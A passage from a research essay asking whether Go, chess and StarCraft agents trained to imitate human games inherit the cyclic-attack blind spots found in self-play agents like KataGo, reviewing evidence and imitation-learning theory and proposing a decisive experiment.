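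This case is not clearly an example of a shared weakness. The behaviour comes from human games, but a person who was still playing would not do it, so it would count as a non-human blunder in a comparison with active players. An adversary that could trigger it would win easily, but the games against random opponents do not show whether anyone could trigger it deliberately.

### StarCraft, where the result measures strength

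StarCraft II has a large archive of recorded human games, and researchers have used it to train agents to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes new agents that learn only from these games. Some imitate the players, and others use reinforcement learning on the recorded games to improve on what the players did. The new agents won 90% of their games against an imitation agent from AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program.

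The older agent's heavy defeat was not an adversarial attack, because the new agents learned from recorded human games and never practised against it, so they could not learn its particular errors. The older agent's lack of skill best explains the result. The best-known version of AlphaStar was trained by reinforcement learning against other agents as well as imitation, so its record does not show how well an agent that only imitates people would perform.

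### Go networks trained on human games

Nobody appears to have published a cyclic attack, by either a trained adversary or a human player, on a Go network that imitates people. Ju and colleagues' network, trained on human games, misjudged rings, but their tests do not show whether an adversary could steer such a network into these positions and win.

In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a network that predicts the moves of human players and is a suitable victim for an adversarial attack. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, it was trained on many games by players of all ranks and from different periods. The user can choose which rank it imitates. In one position from KataGo's release notes, the network predicts that a 20-kyu player, close to a beginner, would simply follow the opponent's last move. It predicts that a 9-dan player would play at a precise weak point, which further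 analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

In a test, this human-trained network would have to choose its moves alone. By default, it runs alongside one of KataGo's ordinary networks, which learned from self-play. If the combined program lost, it would be unclear which network was responsible, and if the ordinary network had trained on ring positions, it could hide a weakness in the human-trained one.

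The network's playing strength may also differ from the rank it imitates. According to the release notes, its predictions are like a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out a sequence of moves in advance, so it will be less accurate at predicting strong players who do read ahead. A strong player may need to read ahead to save a ring, so a network set to 9 dan could lose the ring through lack of skill. Its opponents in the human control should have the rating it earns in play, which may be lower than 9 dan.

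Even so, Go could provide unusually clear evidence. According to the Online-Go forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, older networks trained on human games played at up to 4 or 5 dan without search. The original cyclic adversary reached only about 17 kyu against people. If it beat an imitation agent of 4-dan strength, greater overall skill could not explain the win. Games against 4-dan people would then show whether they fall for the same trap.

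### What is known about Maia

The Maia models are the best-known chess agents that imitate people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes training an AlphaZero-style program on human games instead of self-play, with a separate model for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. The models predicted a player's actual move 46% to 52% of the time, and each did best on players near the rating it had trained on.

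No one appears to have published a trained adversary against Maia, so the evidence concerns how closely the models resemble people, including in their mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single model that accounts for both players' ratings. It predicted human moves better than the earlier models at most levels of move quality. A model that assigns a realistic probability to a human mistake will sometimes make that mistake itself, so these agents probably share some weaknesses with people. But all the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, and bad moves matter most for telling whether a weakness is shared with people or is a blind spot of the model.

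*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) also provides some evidence about how Maia plays in unfamiliar positions. It paired Maia with Leela, an engine that learned by self-play, against Stockfish. At each turn, the team chose at random between Maia's move and Leela's, so Maia often faced positions it might not have reached alone. Maia still showed several known human habits. Compared with Leela, it preferred captures and checks, castled more often, and was more inclined to bring out its major pieces. It did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

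An adversary might exploit such habits, for instance by offering pieces that Maia should not capture. If people of the same rating accepted these offers just as often, Maia would share the weakness with them. The test did not measure whether the habits made Maia lose games, and it compared Maia only with an engine, not with people in the same positions.

Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves cannot rule out a blind spot. If, in one of every 10,000 positions, an agent made a blunder that people would not, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an adversary that could reach such a position in every game might still win most games.

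## Do the blind spots of self-play agents predict those of imitation agents?

The attacks on KataGo are a good reason to expect that imitation agents have exploitable blind spots, but much weaker evidence of what those blind spots are. A Go network trained on human games might also lose rings of stones that people would save, or its flaws might have nothing to do with rings.

Opponents have led chess models into illegal moves and have exploited imitation agents in Diplomacy. These results suggest that imitation agents have blind spots, but not that they share the ring flaw found in self-play agents. Only tests on Go agents can show whether they do, because neither chess nor Diplomacy has anything like a ring of stones.

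The broader claim is nearly trivial unless it means that imitation agents make some errors that people at their level would not. KataGo's losses are relevant because they show that an agent can achieve superhuman results and still make an error that much weaker players would avoid.

### The argument that blind spots carry over

The argument has three premises:

1. Training fits both kinds of agent to a limited set of positions.
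2. An agent can be accurate on average and still make large errors in rare positions.
3. An opponent can make those rare positions common.

Self-play and imitation agents both train on only a tiny part of the game's possible positions. KataGo played more than 50 million games against itself, while the human-trained Go network that Ju and colleagues tested learned from one million games. Imitation agents usually have less data, and they cannot produce more by playing.

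An invented example shows how little a rare error affects average accuracy. Suppose that positions with a ring in danger make up 1 in 10,000 of the positions in human games. An imitation agent chooses the human move 55% of the time in all other positions and never in these. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9999\times 55\%+0.0001\times 0\%=54.9945\%,$$

a drop of about 0.0055 percentage points. A developer would have to test roughly 330 million positions before a drop of this size exceeded two standard errors, and would also have to know that the figure should have been exactly 55%. A test on just 100 ring positions would reveal the problem at once, since the agent would match none of the human moves instead of about 55. But only a developer who already suspected rings would run it.

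If the agent makes 100 moves per game, such positions turn up in at most one ordinary game in 100. But if an opponent can force them in 90% of games and the error is always fatal, the agent loses at least 90% of its games to that opponent, while its measured accuracy stays the same.

The error in this example is an assumption, however. Most positions in the middle of a Go game are new to the agent, and it handles many of them by generalising from similar ones. Low average error is compatible with a blind spot but does not show that one exists.

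It is also uncertain whether an opponent could force the positions. The adversary did this against KataGo, but nobody has shown it against an imitation agent in Go. Imitation agents often choose at random among several likely moves, which would disrupt a memorised attack. If a plan needs 20 particular replies and each has a 90% chance, it succeeds only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). But Pelrine could adjust the ring attack to programs that played differently, so random play would be an unreliable defence.

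### Errors that compound

Imitation agents can also fail without a hostile opponent, because one wrong move can take them into unfamiliar positions, where they are more likely to go wrong again. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the damage from these errors grows no faster than the square of the task's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. A task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert encounters, the agent departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$ on average. If $J$ is the total expected cost, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^{*}$ the expert's, then

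$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon .$$

Roughly, the agent has a chance $\epsilon$ of leaving the expert's path at each of the $T$ steps, and it may then incur the full penalty at every remaining step, up to $T$ of them. In some tasks the extra penalty does grow quadratically with $T$. It can grow more slowly if an expert who took over after a mistake could soon return to a normal situation. An expert could recover this way from many small mistakes in Go, but not from the capture of a huge ring.

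People often distrust imitation because of this theorem, but its assumptions fit board games poorly. With $T=100$ moves and $\epsilon=0.45$, the bound on the extra cost is 4,500, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. In a game of this length, the bound is informative only if the agent departs from the expert less than 1% of the time. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also describes the analysis as assuming a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same situation. Human players vary their moves, so a move that differs from the recorded one may be just as good.

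For adversarial policies, the most important assumption is about where $\epsilon$ is measured. A fixed opponent can count as part of the environment, just as the frozen victim did for the adversary. The theorem then applies only if $\epsilon$ is measured on games that people played against that same opponent, but human records come from games against ordinary players. An opponent that hunts for rings could lead even a perfect copy of a person into positions missing from those records, so the agent can reach unfamiliar positions before it has made any mistake.

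Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger and tested it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. The agent plays, an expert states what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the agent retrains with those answers added to its data. In Go, people could supply moves for positions from games against an adversary. This would be adversarial training with human moves, and it might have the same drawback as KataGo's adversarial training, after which the program resisted the attacks it had trained on but not new variations.

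### When the opponent chooses the positions

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, analyse imitation in games with strategic opponents. They measure the error of a set of copies by

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}=\max_i\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_E}\Bigl[\lVert\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_i^{E}(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1\Bigr],$$

where $\pi_i^E$ is the policy of expert $i$, $\pi_i$ is its copy, and $\mu_E$ gives each position the weight it has in the experts' own games. The distance inside the brackets is 0 if expert and copy behave identically in a position and 2 if they never choose the same action.

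A small error guarantees that the copies score nearly as well when they play each other as the experts did. With $n$ players, no player's score falls by more than $n\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. There is no similar guarantee for exploitability in general, and Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game that shows why.

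In this game, the first player loses a point in one special position because of how the second expert plays there. The position has a weight of at most $\epsilon/2$ in the experts' games. A copy of the second expert behaves identically everywhere else, but in the special position it gives the first player a point. Its measured error is at most $2\times\epsilon/2=\epsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small. Yet the first player's best response changes in every position, because the first player now gains by reaching the special position instead of avoiding it.

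A ring in danger could work the same way. A strong player who expects the opponent to save the ring has no reason to spend dozens of moves surrounding it. The better people are at defending rings, the less often anyone attacks them, and the fewer examples of the defence appear in game records. An imitation agent could then copy everything people normally do and never learn the defence that makes the attack pointless.

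Bergerault and colleagues describe games in which an agent copies experts exactly in every position they reach but is still highly exploitable in other positions. This problem disappears if the experts' games cover every position and the agent matches the experts in all of them, but no collection of Go games can cover every position. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on exploitability that includes a coefficient for this lack of coverage, but Bergerault and colleagues point out that the coefficient can grow without bound.

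In one favourable case, where each expert has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, exploitability is at most $2n\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Human Go players have no such strategy.

These results assume that the experts play an equilibrium, in which none of them could gain by changing policy alone. People do not play Go that well, and their mistakes lead to some recorded positions that such experts would have avoided. The constructed games show that a rare error can be disastrous, but not that such errors are common in trained networks.

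### The argument against carry-over

The opposing argument is that an agent trained on human games need not have KataGo's flaw if the narrow range of opponents in self-play caused it. KataGo practised against copies of itself, while human records contain games by many different players, including games where opponents punished mistakes and games where players judged rings correctly.

Human opponents are more varied, but serious players share ideas about which plans are worth trying. Few would build a small dead group and then spend a hundred moves surrounding the stones around it. Selecting games by strength narrows the range further. Ju and colleagues used only games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan on Tygem, an online Go server. KataGo's human-trained network was trained on games by players of all ranks, so its training data probably includes more odd play.

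Imitation training treats every recorded move as correct, so an agent learns less than one might expect from games in which a mistake is punished. If a player neglects a ring and loses it, the agent learns to neglect the ring when it plays that side and to capture it when it plays the other. Balogh and Jelasity describe a related problem in chess, where models trained on good games cannot tell illegal moves from bad ones because the records contain neither. A value head trained on game results would learn that neglecting the ring tends to lose games, but an agent that only imitates does not use a value head to choose moves.

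It is plausible that people judge rings correctly, but the evidence is largely Pelrine's opinion. If he is right, the recorded moves are good examples wherever a ring is in danger, though there may be too few of them.

Nobody appears to have counted how many positions in human games have a ring in danger. At the invented rate of 1 in 10,000, a million games of 200 moves would contain 20,000 such positions. If each ring stayed in danger for 20 moves, they would come from 1,000 games, or 0.1% of the total. That is close to the 0.08% of self-play games that David Wu first started from ring positions, and KataGo was still vulnerable to retrained adversaries after that training. An imitation agent would therefore be unlikely to learn a general rule about rings from human games at this rate, although the comparison is loose because KataGo plays far more games and learns from them differently.

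Ladders suggest that even many examples may not be enough for a network to learn a pattern. Ju and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million ladder positions from Tygem, with no more than one from each game, so the pattern is common in human play. They trained a small extra output to predict, from their convolutional network's internal values, whether the chased stones would escape, and it was right for only 59% of ladders. The test counted uncertain answers as wrong, so this result is a little further from guessing than it looks. Players also tend to abandon a ladder once they see that it fails, so the game records may seldom show how it would have ended.

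### The nearest direct test

The best evidence on whether the ring flaw recurs comes from the same convolutional network, which never trained by self-play. It lost 70% of its games against the cyclic adversary. These games started from openings taken from 24 of the adversary's games against KataGo, with 30 new games played from each. The loss rate ranged from 20% to 97% depending on the opening.

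The test covers only the end of the attack, because every opening already contained a ring. The adversary had not trained against this network, and one that had might win more often. Ju and colleagues did not have people play from the same openings, and did not train a second copy of the network by self-play for comparison. The network is also not purely an imitation agent, since it has a value head and had time to search before each move in their tests of playing strength.

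Some results suggest that recognising a lost ring and saving a threatened one are separate skills. In three of the 24 games, the network judged the ring's ownership almost perfectly near the end. It still lost between 67% and 93% of its games from the openings with the same numbers as those three games.

Conversely, an imitation agent could save rings that it misjudges. If it had copied beginners' habit of defending when far ahead, it might protect its rings without detecting any danger. Imitation agents could therefore misjudge rings as self-play agents do, even if they did not lose them.

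### What each proposed cause predicts

Whether the flaw should recur depends on what caused it in KataGo:

| Proposed cause | Prediction for an imitation agent in Go | How well the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers misread closed loops | Convolutional networks have the flaw, whatever games they learned from. Pure transformers do not. | The human-trained convolutional network had trouble with rings, but so did a transformer trained by self-play. |
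| Self-play offers too narrow a range of opponents | The flaw is absent or much weaker. | The human-trained network's losses count against this as the only cause. |
| Training includes too few rings in danger | The flaw recurs if human games contain few of them, and adding more should remove it. | The human-trained network fits, but adding ring positions has not cured KataGo. |
| Neural networks learn separate shapes instead of a general rule | The flaw recurs, and each new kind of ring needs its own examples. | Nine rounds of attack and defence fit this in self-play agents. Nobody has tried it with an imitation agent. |

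The last cause follows a suggestion by Tseng and colleagues, who conclude that the programs' shared weakness comes either from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning in general. Ju and colleagues think self-play training might have made their networks lose less often to the adversary, which would count against the self-play explanation, but they did not test this.

Several causes may act together. For example, convolution could make rings harder to learn, and a lack of examples could leave the error uncorrected. But only the self-play explanation predicts that imitation agents should avoid the error, and it has the least support as a complete account. A convolutional network trained on ordinary human games is therefore more likely than not to misjudge some rings. This is less certain for other designs, since Ju and colleagues' network, which mixed transformer and convolutional layers,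 did much better.

The table is of little help in predicting particular flaws in agents that play other games. A shortage of examples and a failure to learn general rules could also affect a chess or Diplomacy agent, but knowing this is not enough to identify the positions in which it would fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If they are, even the broader claim would be weaker outside Go.

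### Weaknesses inherited from people

An imitation agent without blind spots could still be easy to exploit, because people are exploitable too. In 2020, Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries that steered human choices, and an agent that copied those people faithfully would respond to the same steering. Faithful imitation prevents errors that people would not make, but it cannot make the agent safer than the people it copies.

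A frozen copy of a human player may be easier to exploit than the player, because it cannot learn from a defeat. An attacker can also practise against the copy for millions of games and then try the resulting strategy on people. The strategy is more likely to work on them if the copy is more accurate.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes designed to fool image classifiers also shift human judgements, but affect machines far more. An adversary trained against a Go or chess agent might likewise beat people somewhat more often than its general skill would predict, and beat the agent much more often. The agent's weakness would then be partly inherited and partly a blind spot, so a study should report the size of the gap between the agent and people rather than put the agent in one category.

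### An experiment that could decide the question

The most informative experiment would train two networks with the same architecture, size, inputs and outputs, one on human games and the other by self-play. Researchers would then freeze both and have them choose moves without search, so that looking ahead could not explain any difference between them.

The self-play version would probably become much stronger than the human-trained one, so the researchers should attack both its final checkpoint and an earlier one that matches the human-trained network's strength against ordinary opponents. They need both because the weaknesses of KataGo's checkpoints changed during training. A third network could learn by imitating the self-play games. If it failed on rings and the human-trained network did not, the difference would come from the games and not from the use of imitation.

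Each network would face two attacks with equal compute:

- For the broader claim, new adversaries would start from random weights and look for any weakness. The researchers would train several against each victim, since the attack on the simulated runner varied greatly between training runs. They would choose the best adversary on one set of games and measure its win rate on another.
- For the narrower claim, the original cyclic adversary would first play each network as it is and then train further against it. This attack would begin with a known method of capturing rings, so it should find that flaw sooner if it exists.

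People of the same playing strength as the human-trained network would then face the same adversaries, without being warned of the trick. With 100 people playing one game each, the standard error of the adversary's win rate would be at most five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a win rate of 80% from one of 30%. The people and the networks should also judge pairs of positions that differ only in whether a loop is closed. This would show whether an agent understands rings or saves them by habit.

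If the cyclic adversary captured rings from the human-trained network far more often than from people, the network would share KataGo's flaw. If only the new adversaries succeeded, using a different method that people resisted, the network would have a blind spot that KataGo's losses did not reveal. If people lost about as often as the network, that would suggest the network lacks skill or shares a weakness with people.

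A failed attack on the human-trained network would be harder to interpret, since a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Researchers could check the method by using the same compute to attack the self-play network. If only that attack succeeded, training on human games would probably have given some protection. If both attacks failed, the researchers would have learned little about either network.

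The compute required should be manageable. Training the first adversary to beat KataGo with search turned off took 20.4 V100 days, and training the self-play transformer took 563. A ring attack would probably take longer than the first adversary. A first step requiring less compute would be to attack KataGo's existing human-trained network and test the same adversary on people. Without a self-play version of the same design, this could reveal a blind spot but not whether training on human games had made it more or less severe.
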